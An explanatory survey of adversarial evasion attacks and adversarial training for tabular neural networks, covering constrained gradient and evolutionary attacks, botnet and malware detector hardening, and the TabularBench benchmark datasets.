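# Adversarial training and robustness benchmarks for tabular neural networks

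## Tabular data, feature constraints and adversarial training

In tabular data, each row describes one thing, such as a loan application, a network connection, a web address or a patient in intensive care, and each column (a *feature*) holds one fact about it. A classifier predicts a class for each row, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a connection belongs to a botnet. Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, have long been the usual choice, but neural networks are now close behind. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared five neural architectures with XGBoost on loan, phishing, botnet, malware and intensive-care data. The networks came within about 0.02 of XGBoost's AUC, a score for how well a model ranks rows (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

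A small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can change its prediction. An *evasion attack* makes such a change to the input of a model already in use. Researchers first studied this weakness on images. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) credit Ballet and colleagues with first raising the problem for tabular data, in 2019. People with a motive to attack tabular models include borrowers, phishers and botnet operators. *Adversarial training*, the main defence, attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered rows.

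Much of the research on adversarial robustness for tabular data comes from one group at the University of Luxembourg, which includes Thibault Simonetto, Salijona Dyrmishi and Maxime Cordy. The group wrote the best-known attacks, the benchmark that uses them, and the 2025 review, so it produced both the definitions and much of the evidence.

### How a row differs from an image

Every pixel in an image is the same kind of number, usually between 0 and 255. Changing any of them slightly still gives a valid image, and if the total change is small, it still looks like the same picture. In a table, a small change can make a row invalid or noticeably different from the original.

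Columns in tabular data can hold real numbers, integers or categories. A network usually receives a category as a *one-hot* group, which has one column per possible value, with one column set to 1 and the rest to 0. An image-style attack adds a small amount to every column and leaves the group at something like 0.93, 0.04, 0.11, which encodes no category. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a testing tool that treats a group as invalid if it contains a value other than 0 or 1, has several active columns, or has none. Their constrained versions of standard attacks include a cleaning step that rounds decimals in integer columns and keeps only the largest value in each one-hot group.

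Attackers cannot change some columns. In loan records from the US platform Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 columns as fixed because the lender controls them. The lender's system computes some columns only after the attacker fills in the form, using a method the attacker may not know. It can also check the completed row for consistency and quarantine it if it fails, before the model returns a decision.

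The third difference, the relations between columns, causes most of the technical difficulty. For example, a hostname is part of a URL, so the hostname length cannot exceed the URL length. If a URL contains "http", it contains at least one slash. Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt. An attack that changes each column independently will break rules like these almost immediately.

Distance is also less meaningful for tabular data. Researchers usually scale the columns, then cap the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. But Dyrmishi and colleagues note in their 2025 review that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, yet it describes a different applicant, whom a lender might rightly refuse. The L2 cap can also rule out changes that are easy to make in real life. Switching category flips two one-hot columns, a distance of √2, or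 about 1.41, so if those columns keep their 0-to-1 scale, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can never change a category. Simonetto's group uses L2 because it is the most established measure, but acknowledges that nobody has checked the alternatives against human judgment.

### The formal definition

Write x for a row, y for its correct class and h for the classifier. An evasion attack looks for a change δ such that h assigns x + δ to some class other than y. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define the changes open to the attacker as

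Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω }

The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, so the first condition keeps the new row inside a ball of radius ε around the old one. Ω is the set of *feature constraints*, and the symbol ⊨ reads "satisfies". For images the first condition stands alone. Ω holds four types of constraint:

- immutability: the attacker cannot change this column;
- boundaries: the column has a lowest and a highest value;
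- type: the column is continuous, discrete or categorical;
- feature relationships: numerical relations between columns.

A small grammar expresses all four. It has constants, columns, the four arithmetic operations, comparisons, "and", "or", and membership in a list. It can also refer to a column's value before the attack, which helps with botnet data, where an attacker may open extra connections but cannot lower the number already made. TabularBench's documentation shows such rules in code, for example that open accounts must not exceed total accounts and that a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months.

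Any row that comes from a real object satisfies Ω by construction. However, as Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) note in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, every row that satisfies Ω can occur in reality only if Ω captures all the rules of the domain. In practice, people write Ω from the column descriptions, and for the loan data the boundaries are the minimum and maximum values in the training set. If Ω omits a rule, the attacker can make changes that are impossible in reality, so the model looks less robust than it is. If a boundary is too tight, the model looks more robust than it is. *Problem-space* attacks avoid this issue by altering the actual object, such as a malware file, and recomputing the columns from it, but they require much more computation per example.

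### Gradient attacks: penalty, repair and step size

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack on image classifiers. A network's *loss* measures how wrong its answer is. PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves the input a step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back into the ball if it has left. It repeats these steps without using Ω.

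*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), by Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, brought Ω in through the loss. Their constrained version, CPGD, maximises

loss(h(x), y) − the sum of penalty(x, ω) over all rules ω in Ω

Each penalty is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The translation from rule to penalty is mechanical:

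| Rule | Penalty | A broken row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a ≤ b | a − b, or 0 if that is negative | hostname length 30, URL length 25: penalty 5 |
| a = b | the absolute difference | total debt 2.6, parts adding up to 2.7: penalty 0.1 |
| a is in a list | distance to the nearest entry | term 40 months, allowed 36 or 60: penalty 4 |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of the two penalties | |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of the two penalties | |

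An "if" rule doesn't need its own line because it can be written with "or". For example, "if the URL contains http, it contains a slash" means the same as "the URL contains no http, or it contains a slash".

CPGD is elegant but not very effective. Against TabTransformer, a transformer network for tables, it lowered accuracy on the attacked class of a phishing URL dataset from 93.6% to 91.9%. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the attack's design, which shrinks the step size on a fixed schedule, does not adapt to the attack's progress, ignores validity between steps, and uses a single starting point. The schedule alone may explain a lot. With their ten iterations and decay setting, the step shrinks tenfold at every iteration, from ε/10 to ε/100 and so on, so the attack barely moves after its first step.

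Their replacement, CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD), keeps the penalty but changes the rest of the attack. The step starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. The paper's formula for this rule is correct, but the sentence beside it reverses the 75% condition. Momentum mixes a quarter of the previous move into each new one. The attack runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point in the ball, to lower the risk of getting stuck among invalid rows.

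The new, table-specific part of CAPGD is the *repair* step. After each move, for every rule of the form "column = expression", CAPGD sets the column to the value of the expression. Repair does not enforce inequalities, which are still handled by the penalty. It happens after the row is projected back into the ε-ball, so it can move the row outside again. In an example from the TabularBench documentation, the first column must equal the sum of the other two, so repair changes (0, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 2), a move of 3. A final check therefore counts a row as a success only if it satisfies Ω, the model misclassifies it, and it lies within ε of the original.

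On the same phishing model where CPGD left accuracy at 91.9%, CAPGD cut it to 10.9%. Across four datasets and five architectures, CAPGD broke every row that CPGD or LowProFool, an older gradient attack, could break, plus 6,597 that neither could. When Simonetto and colleagues switched off the repair step, only the attacks on loan data got noticeably weaker (TabNet, another transformer-style network, kept 30.4% accuracy instead of 6.3%). This fits how repair works, since the URL relations they describe are inequalities and "if" rules, which give it nothing to overwrite.

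### One row by hand

Take an invented loan model with four columns, in tens of thousands of dollars: mortgage debt 2.0, card debt 1.0, total debt 3.0, income 4.0. Ω has two rules. Total debt equals mortgage plus card debt, and the attacker cannot change income. The model computes a risk score,

0.3 × card + 0.4 × total − 0.5 × income + 2

and flags the loan as a likely default at 1.3 or more. This borrower scores 1.5 and will in fact default, so the model is right. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.5.

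To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score. The direction that increases the loss is therefore 0 for mortgage, −0.3 for card, −0.4 for total and +0.5 for income. Changing income would raise the loss most, but income is immutable, so the attack sets that entry to zero. The remaining vector (0, −0.3, −0.4, 0) has length 0.5, so one full step along it uses up the budget. The new row, (2.0, 0.7, 2.6, 4.0), has a score of 1.25, and the model now passes the loan.

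The row is also nonsense, because 2.0 and 0.7 add up to 2.7 while the total column holds 2.6. The penalty is 0.1.

CPGD would continue from this invalid row and rely on the penalty to correct it. The total is too low, so the penalty equals mortgage plus card minus total, and subtracting it from the loss adds (−1, −1, +1, 0) to the gradient. The next direction becomes (−1, −1.3, +0.6, 0), which reverses the pull on total debt from −0.4 to +0.6. The penalty's pull is also much stronger than the pull toward misclassification, because the formula gives every rule a weight of one whatever its units. This helps explain why CPGD has difficulty causing a misclassification and satisfying the rules at the same time.

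CAPGD immediately repairs the row by setting the total to 2.7. The repaired row (2.0, 0.7, 2.7, 4.0) satisfies both rules and is 0.42 from the original, which is within the budget. Its score of 1.29 is still under the threshold, so the attack has succeeded with a row that could exist. If the threshold had been 1.27, only the row from the plain gradient step would have evaded the model, and an evaluation without the validity check would have counted that invalid row as a successful attack.

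Other researchers enforce the rules differently. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weight of one with an augmented Lagrangian, which gives each rule its own multiplier and squared penalty and changes the multipliers while the attack runs. The attack can then satisfy a rule without an enormous penalty on it, and the user can mark some rules as stricter than others. Another attack, CaFA, mines the relations from the data and passes the attacked row to a SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA to test older kinds of classifier.

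### Evolutionary search, and the combined attack

MOEVA, which comes from the same 2021 paper as CPGD, uses no gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, and it needs only the model's output scores, so it also works on tree ensembles. It keeps a population of altered copies of one row. In each generation it crosses pairs of copies by mixing their column values, mutates some columns at random, and scores the offspring on three objectives:

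1. how strongly the model still favours the correct class;
2. how far the copy lies from the original row;
3. how badly the copy violates Ω, by the same penalties as above.

MOEVA selects the copies that do best on these objectives for the next generation. It keeps the three objectives separate instead of adding them into one loss, which avoids the conflict in the loan example. The search takes time because MOEVA must score a new batch of candidates for every row in each generation.

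The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed. Against TabTransformer on phishing URLs, CAPGD took about 1 second, MOEVA alone took 75 seconds, and CAA took 17 seconds. The two component attacks also fail in different cases. On the loan data, CAPGD cut the VIME network's accuracy to 2.6%, while MOEVA cut it to 24.1%. On the botnet data, CAPGD did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five architectures, while MOEVA cut TabNet's from 96.1% to zero. Overall, Simonetto and colleagues counted 477 rows that only CAPGD broke and 953 that only MOEVA broke.

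All of these percentages are upper bounds on robustness, because a row that survives CAA might still fail under a longer search. RLN, a regularised network, scored 94% on botnet traffic, but its score fell below 40% with twice as many search generations and to zero with ten times as many.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small on the training rows. Mądry and colleagues changed the target to the average loss after the worst allowed attack:

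minimise over θ the average, over rows (x, y), of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of rows with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights still and attack every row in the batch, typically with several steps of PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked rows, with the original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
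4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and throw the attacked rows away.

Attacks on the next batch are computed against the updated weights. Step 3 treats the attacked rows as fixed even though they depend on the weights. The basis for this is Danskin's theorem, which states that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient taken at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still works. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

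If the inner maximum is small for a row, no allowed attack can fool the model on that row. Adversarial training therefore depends on whether the training attack comes close to that maximum. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients, and their experiments on images support this. Even if the conjecture is true, it is not enough for tabular data, because MOEVA, which uses no gradients, breaks botnet detectors that the gradient-based CAPGD cannot.

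The defender must also choose whether to attack within Δ(x), respecting Ω, or run plain PGD and train on rows that may be impossible. When Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA, they trained with plain PGD and evaluated with the constrained attack.

Adversarial training with PGD takes more computation than normal training because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, on top of the pass that updates the weights. Dyrmishi and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on hardening, put the total at 8 to 10 times that of normal training. They distinguish adversarial training from two procedures that need less computation and that people often group with it.

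*Adversarial retraining* attacks a trained model once, adds the attacked rows to the training set with their correct labels, and trains again. It works for any kind of classifier, including trees. Its weakness is that the added rows come from attacks on the old model, so the retrained model's own vulnerabilities remain untested.

*Adversarial fine-tuning* starts with some epochs (full passes over the data) of standard training, then switches to adversarial training on attacked rows only. It computes new attacks at each step of the second phase, as full adversarial training does, but avoids that computation in the first phase.

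### The scores

Suppose a model judges 100 loans, of which 20 will default. Default is the *critical class*, the one an attacker wants to escape.

| | Model flags the loan | Model passes the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrower defaults | 14 | 6 |
| Borrower repays | 30 | 50 |

*Recall* is the share of defaulters that the model flags, 14/20 = 0.70. TabularBench reports recall as "ID accuracy" (for "in-distribution"), which is easy to confuse with plain accuracy. *Precision* is the share of flagged loans that default, 14/44 = 0.32. *Accuracy* is the share of all loans that the model classifies correctly, 64/100 = 0.64.

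The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four cells. Multiply the two correct counts, subtract the product of the two wrong counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(14 × 50 − 30 × 6) / √(44 × 56 × 20 × 80) = 520 / 1,986 ≈ 0.26

A perfect classifier scores 1. One that gives every loan the same answer scores 0.

*AUC* is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. It can't be calculated from the table because it depends on the underlying scores. If the model returned only yes or no, the AUC would be the average of the shares of defaulters and repayers classified correctly, (0.70 + 0.625)/2 ≈ 0.66.

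Simonetto and colleagues report that, after standard training, TabTransformer had a recall of 0.699, precision of 0.314, accuracy of 0.633, MCC of 0.254 and AUC of 0.717 on the real loan data.

A model that labels every loan safe would have accuracy 0.80 on the 100 loans above, higher than the model in the table, but recall 0 and MCC 0. TabNet did this in practice after adversarial training on the loan data, with accuracy 0.799, recall 0 and MCC 0. Its AUC was still 0.656 because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The network ranked risky loans above safe ones to some extent, but every score fell on the same side of the threshold.

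*Robust accuracy*, as TabularBench uses the term, is the share of critical-class rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If the attacker makes the model miss 9 of the 14 defaulters it had flagged, five remain flagged and robust accuracy is 5/20 = 0.25. Many papers instead report the *attack success rate*, which here is 9/14 = 0.64 if the attacker tries only the rows that the model had right. The two numbers do not add up to 1 because the six defaulters that the model missed before the attack count only in the denominator of robust accuracy. Neither number includes the 30 good borrowers whom the model flagged.

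## Botnet traffic and malware: training on cheap examples that could not exist

Plain PGD is fast and available in standard software, but it ignores feature constraints, so many of the rows it generates from a table could never occur. Dyrmishi et al. (2022) tested whether training on such rows protects a model against attackers who must obey the constraints. The training protected botnet detectors completely but gave no protection to a malware detector.

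### Changing the row and changing the file

A malware detector classifies a row of features that software extracts from a file, such as the system functions the file imports and how often each byte value occurs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this step. The files, apps or network recordings form the *problem space* Z, the rows form the *feature space* X, and a function φ maps each object z to its row φ(z). A feature-space attack edits the row, while a problem-space attack applies a series of transformations T to the object, and the model then classifies φ(T(z)).

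An attacker who has found a row that fools the model still needs a file that produces it, and the feature map φ generally has no inverse. For example, if a column records whether an Android app calls a certain function, turning a 0 into a 1 means adding code that makes the call. That code may also set other columns to 1, which Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker may have to remove something the malware needs. φ usually has no gradient either, so the attacker cannot propagate the model's gradient back to the file.

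The attack has to meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, the malware must still work, the result must look normal to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any cleaning before classification. Adding unused permissions to an app, for example, fails the last condition if the defender detects and removes them.

In theory, training on impossible examples that are quick to generate could be enough. A model that resists every row within distance ε of an original row also resists the valid ones, so the defender never has to write down the rules for validity. But training covers only the rows that the training attack finds, and these may be far from the ones a real attacker would produce. Real attackers also don't have to stay within ε. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on feature-space distance matters less for attacks on real objects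 such as apps, and an attacker who pads an app with harmless code can move its row a long way. *How to Train your Antivirus*, a 2024 paper on hardening malware detectors, argues for running the training attack directly on files.

The main objection to doing that is the time and engineering it takes. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per example for PGD on botnet data and 0.95 seconds for FENCE, which respects constraints. On malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds, MOEVA took 36 seconds and AIMED, which rewrites the actual file, took 45.3 seconds. Generating 1,500 malware training examples would take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. An expert also has to write MOEVA's rules, and AIMED has to run live malware in an isolated virtual machine.

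### Botnet detectors

The botnet data come from CTU-13, a set of recordings of traffic on a Czech university network, including traffic from computers infected with known botnets. Each row summarises one minute of traffic in 756 columns, such as the total, smallest and largest number of bytes sent through each of 17 ports (numbered channels for different services). Many columns depend on each other. For example, if an attacker opens another connection, the totals rise and the minimum or maximum may change.

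*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) handles this by changing each family of related columns together. At each step, the attack finds the column with the largest gradient, changes the leading column of its family, such as the number of packets sent on a port, and recalculates the rest of the family from it. If the row is now too far from the original, the attack halves the change and tries again. It only adds traffic, so an attacker can always turn the new row back into connections. In one example, adding 12 connections on port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, made malicious activity look normal.

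FENCE is still a feature-space attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no problem-space attack on botnet detectors, so "realistic" here means the row matches some possible traffic.

They trained the neural network from the FENCE paper on each of three botnets (Neris, Rbot and Virut) in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with FENCE. The training attacks took five steps within an L2 distance of 12. PGD stopped as soon as it fooled the network, which does less harm to clean performance. All of FENCE's rows satisfied the constraints, and none of PGD's did. The test attack was FENCE with 100 steps. In the table, "under FENCE" is the percentage of attacked botnet rows that the network still recognised.

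| Training | Neris: AUC | Neris: under FENCE | Rbot: AUC | Rbot: under FENCE | Virut: AUC | Virut: under FENCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 97.5 | 0 | 63.5 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| PGD | 97.3 | 100 | 63.5 | 100 | 78.8 | 100 |
| FENCE | 96.6 | 100 | 59.6 | 100 | 71.9 | 100 |

PGD training did as well as FENCE training under attack and lowered AUC less on all three botnets. Neris is the most informative case, because FENCE had succeeded against the standard network on every row. Rbot is much less informative, because a detector with an AUC of 63.5 is poor even without an attack.

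The 100% scores under attack call for some caution because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured clean performance on botnet data by AUC alone, which cannot rule out that a network labels almost all traffic as botnet traffic. Such a network can keep its AUC and also score 100% under attack, as some botnet detectors in TabularBench nearly do.

Chernikova and Oprea had already used FENCE for adversarial training on a different task, detecting malicious web domains in a company's logs. The data had 89 columns, of which the attacker could change 31. At an L2 distance of 20, FENCE fooled the standard network on 98.3% of the malicious domains that the network had classified correctly. After 11 epochs of adversarial training, this fell to 16.5%, and the AUC was 89%, the same as the standard network's in cross-validation. The epochs took about seven hours each, more than three days in total. They trained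 and tested with the same attack, so the 16.5% is weak evidence of how the network would perform against a different one.

On the domain data, they also ran a standard image-style attack without constraints and corrected the dependent columns once, at the end. After the correction, only 2 of the 412 domains still fooled the network. The attack had succeeded mostly by breaking the constraints. This is a reason to doubt that training on invalid rows teaches a model much about valid attacks, although the Neris result shows that it sometimes does.

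Work on other network detectors has found smaller gains. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), retraining on adversarial examples cut the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25, with large differences between attacks. The retrained detectors could classify traffic as "adversarial" as well as "normal" or "attack", so some of the gain may come from recognising traces that particular attacks leave.

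### Windows malware

For the malware case, Dyrmishi and colleagues used 17,584 Windows program files, half of them malicious, each described by 24,222 features. Half of the harmless files were packed (compressed or encrypted by a tool) so that the model would not treat packing as a sign of malware. The model was a random forest, which has no gradient to follow, so they ran PGD against a separate neural network with the same AUC, 0.91, and hardened the forest by adversarial retraining.

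The realistic attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a malware file and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works. A genetic algorithm then generates new versions from the most promising ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared it with PGD and two versions of MOEVA, one with written rules and one without. Each attack started from the same 1,500 malware files.

| Examples added to training | Share that obey the written rules | Clean accuracy | Malware still detected after AIMED |
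| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MOEVA without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MOEVA with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The last column counts only files that the model detected before the attack. AIMED got about 24% of them past the original forest and about 5% past the one retrained on AIMED's own examples. Retraining on examples from the other three attacks made almost no difference. That includes MOEVA with rules, whose rows obeyed every constraint the researchers had written down, such as that the number of listed imports cannot exceed the recorded total. Obeying these constraints did not bring the rows any closer to the files that AIMED produces.

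Dyrmishi and colleagues also raised the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, but detection under AIMED stayed flat for all three unrealistic attacks. They concluded that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, no amount of computing will change that. This is a strong claim to base on a fourfold increase. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) dispute similar observations from earlier work, having found that adversarial training of Android detectors could benefit meaningfully from more adversarial examples.

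The botnet and malware cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of realism. In the botnet case, PGD attacked the network being trained and generated new examples at every step, and the test attack also modified rows. In the malware case, PGD attacked a different model from the one being hardened and generated its examples only once, and the test attack modified real files. Any of these differences could explain the failure. Adversarially training a neural network on the malware data and testing it with AIMED would have removed some of the doubt.

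This failure affects Android malware classifiers as well as Windows ones. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that Android classifiers retrained on feature-space attacks were less effective, or completely ineffective, against problem-space attacks, though retraining on one problem-space attack sometimes protected against others.

### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why cheap examples worked in one case and not in the other, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where each attack moves a row. For direction, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the cheap attack and the realistic one move the row the same way and 0 if the two moves are at right angles. For distance, they defined

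aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ)

Here x is the original row, x̂ is its attacked version and D is the distance between two rows. xⁿⁿ is the nearest original row that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. If a malware file is 2 units from the nearest harmless file and the attack moves it 1 unit, its aggressiveness is 0.5. Dividing by the distance to xⁿⁿ makes the measure comparable across datasets.

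| Data | Cosine similarity of PGD and the realistic attack | Aggressiveness of PGD | Aggressiveness of the realistic attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved rows in nearly the same direction. PGD slightly changed every column it was allowed to and FENCE changed only a few, but both changed the number of bytes sent through port 443 the most. On the malware data, the attacks moved rows in different directions. PGD slightly changed almost all of the 24,222 columns, MOEVA changed only byte frequencies, and AIMED changed byte frequencies and imported functions, altering the same 266 columns in every file.

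The evidence on direction is more convincing than the evidence on aggressiveness. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive, but FENCE's figure is about four times PGD's on Neris and Virut. The malware figure of 42.26 is also hard to interpret, because its standard deviation appears to be about 629. A few files must dominate the average, presumably ones with an almost identical harmless file nearby, which makes the denominator tiny. In the study's third case, text classification, training on misspelled words gave only partial protection against synonym swaps, although these two attacks were about as similar in direction as the botnet attacks and even more similar in aggressiveness.

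Bostani and colleagues came to a related view from their Android experiments, that robustness there depends mainly on whether training changes the same features as the real attack. A defender can only check this by making some realistic examples for comparison, but a small sample might be enough to decide whether the unrealistic ones, which are easier to make, are worth using.

### Cheap training on Android features

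In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) applied low-compute adversarial training to Android apps and had the result tested on modified apps. Their data follows DREBIN, a standard scheme with a yes-or-no column for each permission, function call, network address and so on, which gave 1,461,078 columns in the training data.

A gradient step of 0.03 means nothing in a column that holds only 0 or 1, so their attack flips whole columns. It works like this:

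1. Take a batch of apps, add the current set of flips, and update the network's weights on the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the columns, and pick the k columns where it is largest.
3. Flip those columns in the direction that raises the loss, except where the change would break the app. The attack may add a permission, for example, but may not remove one that the app needs.
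4. If more than k columns have now changed, reset some at random. Repeat from step 1 on the same batch, m times in all.

The method reuses each batch m times, so it divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes over the data the same as in standard training.

An ordinary network caught 75.4% of unmodified malware, 15.3% when the attacker could change 25 columns, and 5.2% when the attacker could change 100. After adversarial training with k = 100 and m = 2, the same network caught 84.2%, 37.7% and 9.6%, respectively. Its false alarm rate on harmless apps also rose from 0.4% to 1.6%, so part of the gain may come from flagging apps more readily. A network with different layer sizes, weaker adversarial training and a 0.4% false alarm rate did about as well as the ordinary network, catching 17.0% of malware with 25 changes and 4.3% with 100.

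DeepTrust, the full system, keeps false alarms just under 1% by running a strongly and a weakly trained network in sequence. An app passes as harmless only if it gets a low enough score from both. DeepTrust won the feature-space track of a 2025 competition on robust Android malware detection. In another track, the attack modified the app files themselves, for example by adding permissions or renaming components, and discarded any change that broke the app. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in that track, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report its score. The table gives the share of malware detected when each attack could change at most 100 features.

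| Detector | No attack | Rows changed | Real apps changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM, a linear model with evenly spread weights | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT, a network updated as new apps arrive | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN's original linear model | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Every detector did better against the attack on real apps than against the attack on rows, as expected, because an attacker who edits rows can combine changes that no working app allows. A detector that holds up when the attacker can freely change 100 columns is therefore likely to hold up against a similar attack on files with the same limit. A detector that fails against the row attack may still hold up against the attack on files, and the row scores do not rank the detectors correctly for real apps. C-PCT did worse than SecSVM on rows but three times as well on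 real apps.

DeepTrust's 77.7% may also overstate its robustness. Both attacks search for changes that lower the detector's confidence score. DeepTrust takes that score from different networks at different times, so the score can jump and mislead the search. An attack that did not rely on the score might do better.

### Training on changes that real code can make

Realistic examples can be generated faster than in AIMED. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of code fragments that earlier researchers had cut from harmless Android apps and that an attacker can transplant into malware. It calculates in advance how each fragment changes an app's row, so the attack can run on rows while every step corresponds to a change that an attacker could make to a real app.

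They hardened seven Android detectors in 15 rounds. In each round, a fresh attacker learned by trial and error which fragments to add to evade the current detector. They added every version that evaded it, including those found while the attacker was still learning, to the training data and retrained the detector. For comparison, they did the same with APG, an older attack from Pierazzi and colleagues that greedily picks the most useful fragment each time. In the tests, both attackers had full access to the detector. F1, the last column, combines precision and recall into one score out of 100.

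| Trained against | Malware that evades detection with REPLICANT | Malware that evades detection with APG | F1 on unattacked apps, first month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | – | 80.4 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |

Both kinds of training used realistic changes, but the results were very different. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. APG always takes the greedy choice, so its examples cover only a few routes to evasion, while an attacker that is still learning tries many.

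The effect of hardening on unattacked apps depended heavily on the detector. F1 went from 79.4 to 80.1 for DeepDrebin, a neural network, but fell from 78.7 to 60.8 for SecSVM. The random forest hardened best. Only 1.9% of malware evaded it with REPLICANT, and its F1 slipped from 83.3 to 81.8. The use of a forest therefore probably doesn't explain why retraining on easily generated examples failed on Windows malware.

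Realistic examples also have limits. Bostani and colleagues found that they help preserve accuracy on unattacked apps but improve robustness only under some conditions. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against half of the code fragments, then gave the attacker the rest in stages. REPLICANT got 8.7% of malware past the detectors with the original half and 91.3% with the full set. Detectors trained against APG did slightly worse, at 96.1%. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders have to repeat adversarial training as attackers acquire new methods.

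## TabularBench: datasets, models, attack and scoring

The studies of botnet and malware detectors each used their own data, attack and measure of success, so nobody can use them to rank defences. The wider literature has the same problem. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues found 53 papers with new attacks on tabular models, spread over 46 venues. Only 19 tested the attack against any defence, and 15 of those tried just one. The papers also differed in which feature constraints they considered.

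| Constraints the attack takes into account | Papers, out of 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Types and bounds | 38 |
| Columns that cannot change | 33 |
| Relations between columns | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

Even these counts are generous, because some of the 28 papers relied on a generative model to keep the relations intact. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the rows from such models broke the rules.

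Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), who also co-wrote the review, built TabularBench to remove these differences. It tests every model with the same attack under the same written rules and computes every score with the same formula.

### Five datasets with written rules

A dataset had to meet four conditions to get in:

- it is public, with clear definitions of its columns and preprocessing;
- it comes from a real application and contains no simulated data;
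- it supports a meaningful yes-or-no prediction;
- it has relations between columns, either documented or easy to infer from the column definitions.

Simonetto and colleagues found only five that qualified. In the table, the last column gives the share of rows in the critical class.

| Data | Critical class | Rows | Columns | Constraints | Critical rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTU | botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
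| LCLD | loans that default | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| Malware | malicious Windows files | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 54.5% |
| URL | phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| WiDS | intensive-care patients who die | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

Some of these numbers differ between the paper's main text and its appendix. The appendix lists 47 columns and 10 constraints for the loan data, and 30 constraints for the intensive-care data. The loan data's 47 columns include one-hot columns, so 28 is probably the count before encoding.

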